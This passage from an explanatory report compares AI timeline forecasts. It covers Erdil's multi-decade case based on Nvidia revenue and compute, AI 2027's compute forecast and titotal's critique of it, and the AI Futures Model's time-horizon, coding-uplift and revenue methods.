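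The planner's certainty about the future adds less than one might expect from the $20 trillion. By the formula for chip spending, $200 billion in the first year buys chips equal to about 1.3 times the existing stock. Spending a hundred times as much, $20 trillion, buys about 5.1 times the existing stock, which is only about four times as many new chips.

A 2034 date doesn't depend on such a planner. With the default settings, training compute has to grow by 8.3 orders of magnitude from the start of 2025. If effective compute for the largest run kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, that would take about eight years, until early 2033.

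At these growth rates, even a much higher training requirement would be met in less than twenty years. If the requirement were 10^41 FLOP, the top of GATE's range, and software improvement were limited to its 10,000-fold maximum, hardware compute would have to grow by 8.8 orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold a year, this takes about 16 years. A forecaster with a twenty-year median therefore has to expect compute to grow more slowly than it has, or something other than compute to hold automation back.

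## Why did Ege Erdil expect full automation of remote work to take decades?

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median estimate of about 20 years from April 2025 for the full automation of remote work, meaning all the jobs that people can do from home. He put the chance of it happening within ten years at 30%.

Erdil's view was his own and not Epoch AI's, and many of his colleagues there expected automation much sooner. He debated one of them, Matthew Barnett, on an Epoch AI podcast about timelines. Barnett thought only a few major obstacles remained and that more compute and training would probably remove them. Erdil suspected that solving each problem would reveal others.

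Erdil had no doubt that AI would eventually transform the economy, and he expected explosive growth once it had automated much of the world's work. He thought full automation of remote work would take decades because revenue growth would slow, AI could not greatly speed up its own development before then, and AI workers would need a lot of compute.

### Twenty trillion dollars of remote work

Erdil chose to extrapolate revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and the share of US income that goes to workers has changed so slowly that extrapolating it would put full automation a century or more away. He used Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes its results every quarter and sells chips to both AI developers and large technology companies.

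He then estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation. About 60% of US output goes to workers, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. He reduced this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

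Nvidia's revenue was about $39 billion in the quarter to January 2025, or $157 billion annualized. Annual revenue would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion. Erdil calculated that this would take seven to eight years if revenue kept growing exponentially at its past average rate.

Erdil didn't expect Nvidia's revenue to keep growing exponentially. Since early 2023, its annualised revenue had risen by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years to reach the threshold. Erdil thought this linear projection was far too pessimistic, so he preferred a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

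Erdil acknowledged that the exact figure of 30% is important for the date. But he thought that any slowdown would be enough to give multi-decade timelines, and the arithmetic doesn't support that. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes longer as growth slows:

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
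| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |

A mild slowdown delays full automation of remote work by only a few years. Erdil's 20-year median requires a fall of about 25% per doubling, and one industry's history is weak evidence for choosing 25% over 10%.

The threshold is also open to question, because Nvidia's revenue measures spending on chips rather than the value of the work the chips do. Companies may buy chips years before AI can do the work, or AI may do all remote work for much less than people now earn. At a fifth of current wages, the threshold would be $4 trillion, more than two doublings lower.

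Seven weeks earlier, Erdil (2025) had warned in *What AI can currently do is not the story* against forecasting from what AI could already do or from how fast it was improving. In 2016, nobody extrapolating from existing systems would have listed programming or answering questions among AI's main abilities. He recommended starting from the human brain, which shows that 10^15 FLOP/s and about 10^24 FLOP of lifetime learning are enough with the right algorithm.

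Developers already had that much compute but lacked the algorithm. They had used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total, and Erdil assumed that finding the algorithm might take anywhere from that amount to 10^45 FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely. He expected this total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Three orders of magnitude out of 15 give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then, which he halved to allow for errors in the model. He considered the resulting 10% a low estimate, since developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

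The two essays are compatible, because a forecaster can give human-level AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and still have a median in the 2040s. However, the revenue argument is the kind of extrapolation that the first essay gives reasons to distrust. A new training method could raise revenue suddenly, as one had already raised scores in mathematics.

### Can AI speed up its own development?

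Many forecasts of less than ten years depend on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. Erdil considered this unlikely for three reasons:

- Research involves much more than writing code and reasoning about results, so automating it may be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general.
- Researchers need compute and data to test their ideas. If AI supplied vastly more research labour but the rest stayed the same, progress would soon be limited by experiments.
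- Many important improvements in software work only at large scale, so software progress might slow down if compute stopped growing.

Gundlach and colleagues' later experiments support the last point, since they found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with compute.

The second point is the main dispute, and a calculation shows how much depends on it. By Greenblatt's formula, a hundred times more labour with the same compute would make research 100^0.55, or about 12.6, times faster. Suppose instead that labour is a poor substitute for compute:

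R = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research speed, L is labour and E is compute for experiments, all relative to today. With ρ at −0.65, the value GATE uses for different kinds of work, a hundred times more labour makes research only 3.1 times faster, and unlimited labour makes it 3.4 times faster. Both versions fit a history of labour and compute growing together, so past growth alone can't easily show which is right.

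Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He admitted that his arguments against this were "not very strong", and thought such a speedup was about as likely as not if they were wrong. If it could happen only if they were wrong, his 10% implies an 80% chance that they are right, which is high for arguments he considered weak.

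Critics also ask why AI research should be so close to the point where more labour stops helping. If every researcher thought 50 times more slowly, progress would presumably slow a great deal. Anyone who expects faster thinking to barely speed up progress must explain why the gains run out near the present balance of labour and compute. One possible answer is that companies already hire researchers until another one adds little without more chips.

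The best later evidence is that Anthropic's pace of improvement nearly doubled, which METR attributed mostly to AI's help with research. This is far less than a tenfold acceleration, and Anthropic's compute was growing at the same time. But Erdil had also expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right, a smaller acceleration came much earlier.

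### How much compute would AI workers need?

Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic. Erdil estimated that they are about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the research tasks that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. He explained this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Machines easily surpass people at long division because people didn't evolve to do it. They have much less of an advantage at acting in a complicated world, which evolution did prepare people for.

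Reasoning models fitted this pattern because they use a lot of inference, and Erdil expected costs to rise further as developers gave models longer and more varied work. He therefore expected the first AI systems able to do all remote work to need at least as much compute as the brains of the people they replaced.

He calculated how much compute the world might have in 20 years. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. This is 300 times the 10^18 FLOP a year that GATE assumes for 2025, and corresponds to an improvement of 33% a year. With $10 trillion of spending a year, which Erdil called generous, the world could buy

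3 × 10^20 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^33 FLOP

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 10^26 FLOP/s. Eight billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to about 10^25 FLOP/s, so the chips would have about ten times the capacity of all human brains. Erdil considered this a reasonable default for when AI work would overtake human work in economic importance, since nobody knew whether AI would use compute better or worse than brains.

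The next table shows how the date changes if an AI worker needs a tenth of a brain's compute or ten times as much. In Erdil's scenario, capacity grows about 66% a year, from the 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 to 10^26 FLOP/s twenty years later. The last column instead starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025, at 10^15 FLOP/s each. It assumes the stock keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025.

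| Compute per AI worker | Capacity needed to match all human brains | Erdil's scenario | Capacity triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP/s | late 2035 | mid-2029 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP/s | mid-2040 | 2031 |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP/s | about 2045 | 2033 |

A tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by about four and a half years in Erdil's scenario, and by about two years if capacity triples every year. The growth rate matters more, but capacity probably cannot keep tripling until 2031. Even if chips improve 33% a year, 10^25 FLOP/s of capacity in 2031 would cost around $50 trillion, nearly half of the world's current annual output. Total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and already took most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies.

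A bigger problem with the comparison is that Erdil argued AI would need as much compute as the people who do remote work, but then used the brains of everyone alive. Suppose a billion people do remote work for 40 of the week's 168 hours. Replacing them would take an average of 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, about a fortieth of the capacity needed to match all human brains. In Erdil's scenario, the world's chips reach that level in early 2033. Developers also need chips for training and experiments, but reserving half of them for that would delay the date by less than a year and a half.

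At the rate Epoch AI estimates costs are falling, AI workers that at first cost ten times too much would become affordable within a year and a half. Erdil's point about expensive agents therefore applies more to the first months of automation than to the date of full automation.

### Faster and more capable workers

Greenblatt objected that Erdil's picture leaves out AI that is much faster or more capable than any human. He imagined hundreds of thousands of AI systems, each running 50 times faster than a person, that surpass the best human experts by as much as those experts surpass an average person. Their number and speed alone would make them equivalent to more than ten million workers. Greenblatt thought many fields would advance much faster with such a workforce.

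Users can already pay more to run a model over ten times faster. If speed is very valuable in a few fields, such as AI research, companies will pay for it there first, long before they have enough chips to automate ordinary office work. The best human researchers are also scarce, so an AI that matched them would be worth far more per FLOP than one that matched an average employee. If developers concentrate on the most valuable work, AI might be far more capable than people by the time it does all remote work.

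One could reply that Erdil's calculation does allow for ability and speed, since a better worker counts as one that needs less compute for the same work. On this reading, he didn't expect the first AI systems that could do all remote work to be much faster or more capable than people. But adjusting the average doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about order, because the calculation treats all work as interchangeable, while a small number of exceptional AI researchers could change how fast everything else improves.

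Erdil acknowledged that companies can train a model once and run many copies, and that they can use scarce compute to replace their most productive workers first. He expected these advantages to matter in the long run, but not soon, because AI systems already had such advantages and still earned little money per chip.

Greenblatt gave a 65% to 70% chance of full automation within ten years, compared with Erdil's 30%. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Greenblatt said he expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and to outperform people at any job around 2033. 2033 is about eight years after Erdil's essay, close to what Erdil's revenue trend gives without a slowdown.

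### Nvidia's revenue after the forecast

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter and $57.0 billion a year earlier. Starting from the quarter to January 2025, Erdil's paths would have led to these amounts:

| Path | Revenue in the quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linear, $20 billion more annualised revenue each quarter | $74 billion |
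| Growth slows by 30% with each doubling | $102 billion to $113 billion |
| Exponential, reaching $20 trillion in seven to eight years | $114 billion to $132 billion |
| Actual | $115.8 billion |

Revenue has clearly not followed the linear path. In the latest quarter, annualised revenue rose by $78 billion, almost four times the $20 billion that Erdil had observed. The actual total is at the low end of the exponential path but only slightly above the path with a slowdown, so it doesn't distinguish well between the two.

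The growth rate distinguishes them better. On the slowing path, revenue should by now be growing about 60% a year, but it grew 103%. If it keeps doubling yearly, it will reach $20 trillion in early 2032. If growth slows by 30% with each doubling from now on, it will get there in late 2040, about ten years earlier than the same assumption gave in early 2025. A forecaster who still expects the slowdown to begin soon should therefore forecast a considerably earlier date than Erdil did.

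Nvidia seems to be preparing for more growth. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $390 billion of purchases from suppliers, including $203 billion for the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. Nvidia now spends about a quarter of its revenue on making what it sells. If that ratio holds and all of the $203 billion goes into products sold that year, the purchases would support about $800 billion of revenue, compared with $463 billion a year at the latest rate. But the commitments include memory bought under multi-year contracts, and demand could still fall short.

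Some of the current demand may also depend on Nvidia's own money. Over the past year, sales to AI cloud providers and to industrial and other business customers rose 195%, while sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71%. The first group accounted for more than half of the growth in data-centre revenue. Business Today's *US SEC launches probe into potential accounting issues at Nvidia* reports that Nvidia has backed cloud providers and guaranteed data-centre projects that use its chips, which critics think makes its revenue harder to judge. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would be much more selective about such deals.

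Nvidia has also delayed its full quarterly filing during a review by an independent board committee. Reuters' *US SEC's Nvidia probe focuses on potential accounting irregularities* cites two unnamed people who said the US securities regulator was examining possible accounting problems. The regulator declined to comment, and an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. But Erdil's forecast rests on Nvidia's revenue, so errors in the company's accounts could distort it. He had picked Nvidia partly because its filings were public.

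### Revenue per chip

Erdil also supported his claim about inference with the AI industry's revenue per unit of computing power. In early 2025 the world had a few million H100-equivalents, and he estimated that the industry's yearly revenue was in the low tens of billions of dollars, or about $10,000 per H100-equivalent. That is close to the world's yearly economic output per person. Since an H100 does about as many operations per second as Erdil assumes for a brain, he concluded that AI was no more productive than an average worker with the same computing power. Revenue per H100-equivalent had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, although models had improved enormously. He expected no dramatic increase before broad automation, and said a fall by 2030 wouldn't surprise him.

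Critics doubt that this figure measures productivity. When companies compete to sell AI services, prices stay close to the cost of the chips, however useful the services are. Renting 10^15 FLOP/s cost about $2 an hour, or $17,500 a year, so revenue per chip was likely near that. Users may get far more value from a model than it costs to run. Revenue per chip would then stay flat even as AI became much more productive, until chips became so scarce that their price rose.

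Erdil's number can be checked against later figures for one company, Anthropic. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, when the company probably had at least 1 million H100-equivalents. That gives at most $9,000 per chip, almost exactly Erdil's number. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion by the end of March 2026 and, according to less certain press reports, had approached $45 billion by May.

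There is no matching count of Anthropic's chips for 2026. If Anthropic started the year with about a million H100-equivalents and its computing capacity grew fourfold a year, it had about 1.4 million at the end of March and 1.7 million in mid-May. Revenue per chip would then have risen to about $21,000 and $26,000. Both revenue-per-chip estimates are too high if Anthropic started with more chips or added them faster.

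Anthropic's reported compute spending supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. It was about $3 billion in the first quarter, an annual rate of $12 billion, and the company expected it to double in the second. At the end of March, annualised revenue was about 2.5 times annualised compute spending. The ratio falls to about 1.9 with the reported May revenue and the higher second-quarter spending.

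Revenue per chip has therefore probably at least doubled at Anthropic, which Erdil didn't expect to happen so early. The reason is less clear, but part of the increase may reflect scarcity, since rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in 2026 as demand grew. Anthropic is also the fastest-growing large developer, and the frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI chips. The whole industry would have needed $160 billion of revenue a year to earn $10,000 on each of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. Erdil's figure may still have been about right for the world as a whole, or even too high.

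### Erdil's later position

Fortune reported that Erdil left Epoch AI in 2025 to join Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, along with Barnett and Epoch AI's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu. In an interview about the company, Erdil and Besiroglu gave dates of 2045 or later and predicted an economy that would eventually double every year or two. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger thezvi strongly disagreed with many of their arguments but found some of their points excellent.

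Erdil appears not to have published a new date since then. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks him and other prominent forecasters, found that everyone on its list who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Some forecasters with much shorter timelines have started using revenue as evidence, as Erdil does. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added it to its model as a second basis for forecasting, alongside METR's time horizon.

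## How did AI 2027 and its successor model treat compute?

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, the same month as Erdil's essay. It is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates all of its coding in early 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project and wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

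AI 2027 comes with a detailed compute forecast, but its date didn't depend much on that forecast. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland says the team did much of the compute forecast early and copied it into the story, and that adjusting the numbers later generally wouldn't have changed much else. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the team began writing in 2024. He thought models were already good at most things except long projects, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on those might be enough for AGI.

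### OpenBrain's chips

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. That rate combines a 1.35-fold annual improvement in chips with 1.65-fold annual growth in production. He expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production until the end of 2027, and the supply of silicon wafers to slow it further after that.

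He also expected the leading company's share of the world's AI compute to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20%, growing 1.5-fold a year. The company's own compute would therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year, from an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 15 million in late 2027. Dean forecast how the company would use it:

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
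|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 24% | 16% | 1% |
| RL and other post-training | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

AI 2027 anticipated the move away from pretraining. In its scenario, OpenBrain does no large pretraining runs in 2027 and keeps improving the big model it trained in 2026, almost entirely through post-training. Pretraining compute still grows from about 60,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents because total compute grows so much, while compute for experiments grows from 10,000 to more than 5 million.

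In AI 2027's compute forecast, Romeo Dean assigns 6% of the leading company's compute to running AI researchers, which in late 2027 is enough for 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second. He kept the share low because running more AI researchers would leave fewer chips for their experiments.

Dean's forecast of the number of chips has held up well so far. He predicted a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating. He also predicted that the leading company would use an average of 1 million during 2025, and OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.7 million that year.

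Dean's forecast of how companies would use the chips, which he called a best guess, has been less accurate. In the scenario, OpenBrain finishes a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in February 2026. That is eight times the largest known run, Grok 4's, although developers may have done larger ones without disclosing them. Dean also assumed that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for training as for experiments in 2024, but Epoch AI later found that experiments had used most of it. Companies had about as many chips as he expected but seem to have used a much smaller share of them for any single model.

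### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

The timeline forecast that accompanied AI 2027 predicts when a company will have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI that does as much for the company as if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and each had 30 copies. Lifland and his colleagues estimated the date in two ways.

The time-horizon method extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, to a length that seems sufficient for a superhuman coder. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would keep doubling at a constant pace, a 45% chance that each doubling would be faster than the last, and a 10% chance that growth would slow. The method also allows for AI speeding up research and for companies having better models internally than they have released.

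In the other method, benchmarks and gaps, the forecasters first estimate when AI will reach the top score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. They then add time for each difference between those tasks and real work, such as larger codebases and slower feedback.

With every parameter set to its median, the time-horizon method gave an arrival date for a superhuman coder of January 2027 if the time horizon's doublings get faster and September 2028 if they don't. The benchmarks-and-gaps method gave a median of December 2028. The forecasters' own overall medians were 2030 for Lifland, who expected the model to have flaws he hadn't found, and 2028 for Kokotajlo.

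Neither method needs an estimate of how many FLOP it takes to train a superhuman coder, which was the central quantity in Cotra's model. Compute affects only how fast AI moves along the trend. Lifland told AXRP that he measures time horizons against the logarithm of effective compute rather than calendar time, because investment, chip production and hiring can't keep growing at their recent rates for long. If their growth slows, the same improvement in AI takes longer.

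### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline forecast. One of its main objections was that a curve whose doublings keep getting faster leads to an early date almost regardless of what current models can do.

Shrinking doubling times make the forecast date less sensitive to the starting time horizon. Suppose the next doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 50 months in total. A model that starts with a 15-minute horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in about 37 months, and one that starts at one second takes about 45. The starting horizon is 900 times shorter, but the date is only about eight months later. If every doubling took five months, the difference would be about four years.

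titotal also argued that this curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly, and that a graph the forecasters had publicised didn't match the curves their model produced. The benchmarks-and-gaps method had its own problems. The forecasters had guessed the maximum score on RE-Bench, and their forecast for that benchmark was inconsistent with their forecast for time horizons.

The forecasters apologised for the graph and dropped one of their arguments for faster doublings, which had relied on the gap between companies' internal and public models. They also agreed that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out, but defended the guess about its maximum score as better than fitting no curve at all. In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median to 2033, about two years later than his median when AI 2027 came out. He attributed the change to corrections to the model and to a METR study in which experienced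 programmers worked more slowly with AI.

Lifland kept the assumption that doublings get faster for theoretical reasons. If AI eventually outperforms people on coding tasks of any length, its time horizon becomes infinite, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. These arguments support expecting an acceleration at some point but don't establish when it would start. He considers the shape of the curve one of the method's two biggest weaknesses, along with the choice of the horizon that counts as full automation.

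### From time horizon to effective compute

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, because an automated coder doesn't have to be as efficient.

Like Cotra's model, the new model has a compute requirement, but it derives the requirement from time horizons rather than comparisons with the brain. It first estimates how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, and matches each past AI model's time horizon to the effective compute at its release date. It then extrapolates this relationship to the time horizon an automated coder needs, which gives the effective compute required.

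Suppose effective compute has grown tenfold a year while the horizon has doubled every four months. Each doubling then takes a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute. Going from a half-hour horizon to a working year takes about 12 doublings, or four orders of magnitude. If each doubling instead takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the last, the total is 2.4 orders of magnitude. At the same growth rate, an automated coder would arrive in four years in the first case and 2.4 in the second. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year instead, both times would double.

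In a comment under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of the model's developers wrote that the time horizon is used only to set the model's compute requirement. The model could take that requirement from the biological anchors instead.

Another commenter, who had discussed the model with the team, summarised the rest of it in equations. Leaving out some details, they are:

E = C × S

R = T × X

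X = (α × K^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

- E is effective compute, C is training compute and S is software efficiency.
- R is research effort, the product of research taste T and the rate of experiments X.
- K is the compute available for experiments, and α sets how much it matters relative to coding.
- L is coding labour by people and AI, after a penalty for working in parallel. Four times as many coders count as only twice as much labour.
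- ρ is −0.155 by default, so more coding can only partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute.
- β sets how much harder software gets to improve as it becomes more efficient.

Research taste is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a typical researcher does. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI takes over decisions about experiments from the researchers whose taste it surpasses, starting with the weakest.

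Research taste matters most after coding is automated, because a company with unlimited coders still has limited compute for experiments. The developers are very unsure how much this limit would slow research. Their 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold. Erdil's argument about experiments implies a value near the bottom of that range.

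### Fixed shares and no separate RL

The AI Futures Model divides a company's compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders. AI 2027 moved compute towards experiments as AI researchers improved, and GATE calculates the best division. A commenter asked why the new model didn't do the same, and one of the developers replied that it would complicate the calculations and that "optimal" is hard to define. For example, a company that wanted as much effective compute as possible by the end of the year would put all its compute into experiments first, then switch entirely to training.

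The equations have no separate term for RL. A FLOP of RL training counts the same as a FLOP of pretraining, and any further gain from RL counts as software efficiency. Inference appears only as the compute that runs AI coders. More inference compute gives the company more coding labour, but in the equations, longer thinking doesn't make a given model more capable.

RL therefore affects the forecast mostly through the time-horizon data. If horizons grew quickly because companies were increasing RL training from a small base, the model treats that pace as a lasting relation between effective compute and time horizon. In December, Kokotajlo suspected that RL scaling had caused the fast growth and expected growth to slow, but he had to account for this through his choice of parameters.

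The model also has no separate term for data. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, an assumption that may fail if companies can't find enough RL tasks. Partly for this reason, Lifland moved his overall forecast later.

### Where the five-year delay came from

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the AI 2027 version with faster doublings. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the delay into four parts:

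| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before full automation of coding | about 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| Compute for experiments limits software progress | about 1 year later |

The largest part corrected two mistakes about AI's help with research. AI 2027's model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, improvements become harder to find, so the speedup from extra research fades. If β is 1, permanently doubling research effort eventually makes software twice as efficient as it would have been, but doesn't double its long-run growth rate.

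The old model also overestimated how much AI systems speed up research when they are still far from full automation. It gave a system halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, half of the superhuman coder's speed-up on a logarithmic scale. In AI 2027 a superhuman coder makes AI research four times faster, so a system halfway there would already make it about twice as fast. Half of this error came from a bug and half from an optimistic choice of method.

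Most of the delay therefore came from corrections to the model, and none of the listed causes was new information about pretraining. Only about 0.6 years of the delay was attributed directly to new measurements, because METR's time horizon at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than Lifland expected.

Compute nevertheless became more important to the forecast date. About two of the five years come from slower growth in inputs and the need for experiment compute. The AI Futures Project also gives slower input growth as one reason for the forecast's long tail of late dates. If full automation hasn't happened by the early 2030s, companies will be adding compute and researchers more slowly.

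### Model output and personal forecasts

According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Washington Post and others exaggerated the change in the forecast by comparing the most likely year in the old one with a median from the new model. They also presented results calculated with Lifland's parameters as Kokotajlo's view.

In December 2025, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030 with Lifland's parameters and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Lifland then added about a year and a half for data shortages and undiscovered errors, and put his 90th percentile at 2085. Kokotajlo added a year, partly out of caution. He intuitively thought an automated coder was less than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model.

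The forecasters' overall medians have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The milestone in the second row is easier to reach than the one in the first, so the real delay in 2025 was somewhat larger than the difference between the dates.

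With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model's date depends heavily on the shape of the trend. In December, replacing his curve with a constant doubling time moved the date from 2029 to 2034. Also setting the horizon's doubling time to four months, roughly its pace since 2024, brought the date forward to 2030.

Lifland also adjusted the model's forecast for the years after an automated coder, this time toward faster progress. With his parameters, the model gave a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of that milestone, and he raised this to 60%. The model leaves out AI's contributions to chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy, all of which could increase the supply of compute.

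### The April update

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) explains why he and Lifland moved their forecasts to earlier dates in April. They had switched to METR's revised set of tasks and added results for newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6, and reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

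These last two changes roughly account for Kokotajlo's new date. His previous median, slightly revised since December, was late 2029, about 3.8 years from January 2026. Multiplying that by 4/5.5 gives 2.8 years. Going from three years to one saves about 1.6 doublings, or up to six months, which brings the date to the spring or summer of 2028.

All four changes concern time horizons, not how much compute companies had or how they divided it. Kokotajlo also mentions that Anthropic's revenue from coding agents was growing rapidly and that some researchers at AI companies still expected automation sooner than he did.

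### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project looked for a basis for its forecasts other than the time horizon, and added coding uplift and revenue in its next update, in August 2026. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers work, and the forecasters now give it the most weight.

In its simple form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Without any AI help, uplift is 1, so subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution. The time until an automated coder arrives is

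t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

- u is the uplift today, for which Kokotajlo's median is 2.
- U is the uplift at which a company would have an automated coder, for which he uses 20.
- d is the doubling time of uplift minus 1, for which he uses 5 months.

With these values, t is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. The required uplift is a guess, but it has little effect on the date. Using 32, the value the full model implies, moves the date only to September 2028.

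Kokotajlo's estimate of today's uplift is also uncertain, and it matters more. He treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these results were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. The formula gives a date of spring 2030 for an automated coder if today's uplift is 1.04, and September 2027 if it is 4.

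The doubling time comes mainly from the same company's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters adjusted this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually far above the trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The two surveys also had different respondents, and the 1.25 came from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool.

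Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always overestimate it by the same factor, the growth rate is still roughly usable, but two surveys can't show whether that factor grew.

A commenter on the update argued that AI could make programmers 20 times faster and still not be able to replace them, if they do some step that AI can't do at all. The commenter thought that evidence of AI working independently should count for much more. The full model assumes that AI eventually learns every coding task, so this problem doesn't arise in it.

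Figures in METR's later assessment of Anthropic, from October, imply that AI's help alone made the company's progress about 1.7 times faster. The uplift in coding itself was probably higher, since coding is only part of research, and this fits Kokotajlo's figure of 2 much better than his lower bound. Tadepalli's correction for R&D compute would reduce both figures.

### Revenue and the agreement between methods

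The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point increase in score. The forecasters extend this relation to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just developed an automated coder. Unlike Erdil's extrapolation, the method uses AI developers' revenue rather than Nvidia's, and its projection slows if growth in compute slows. The forecasters assume that revenue will grow 5- to 7-fold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold a year.

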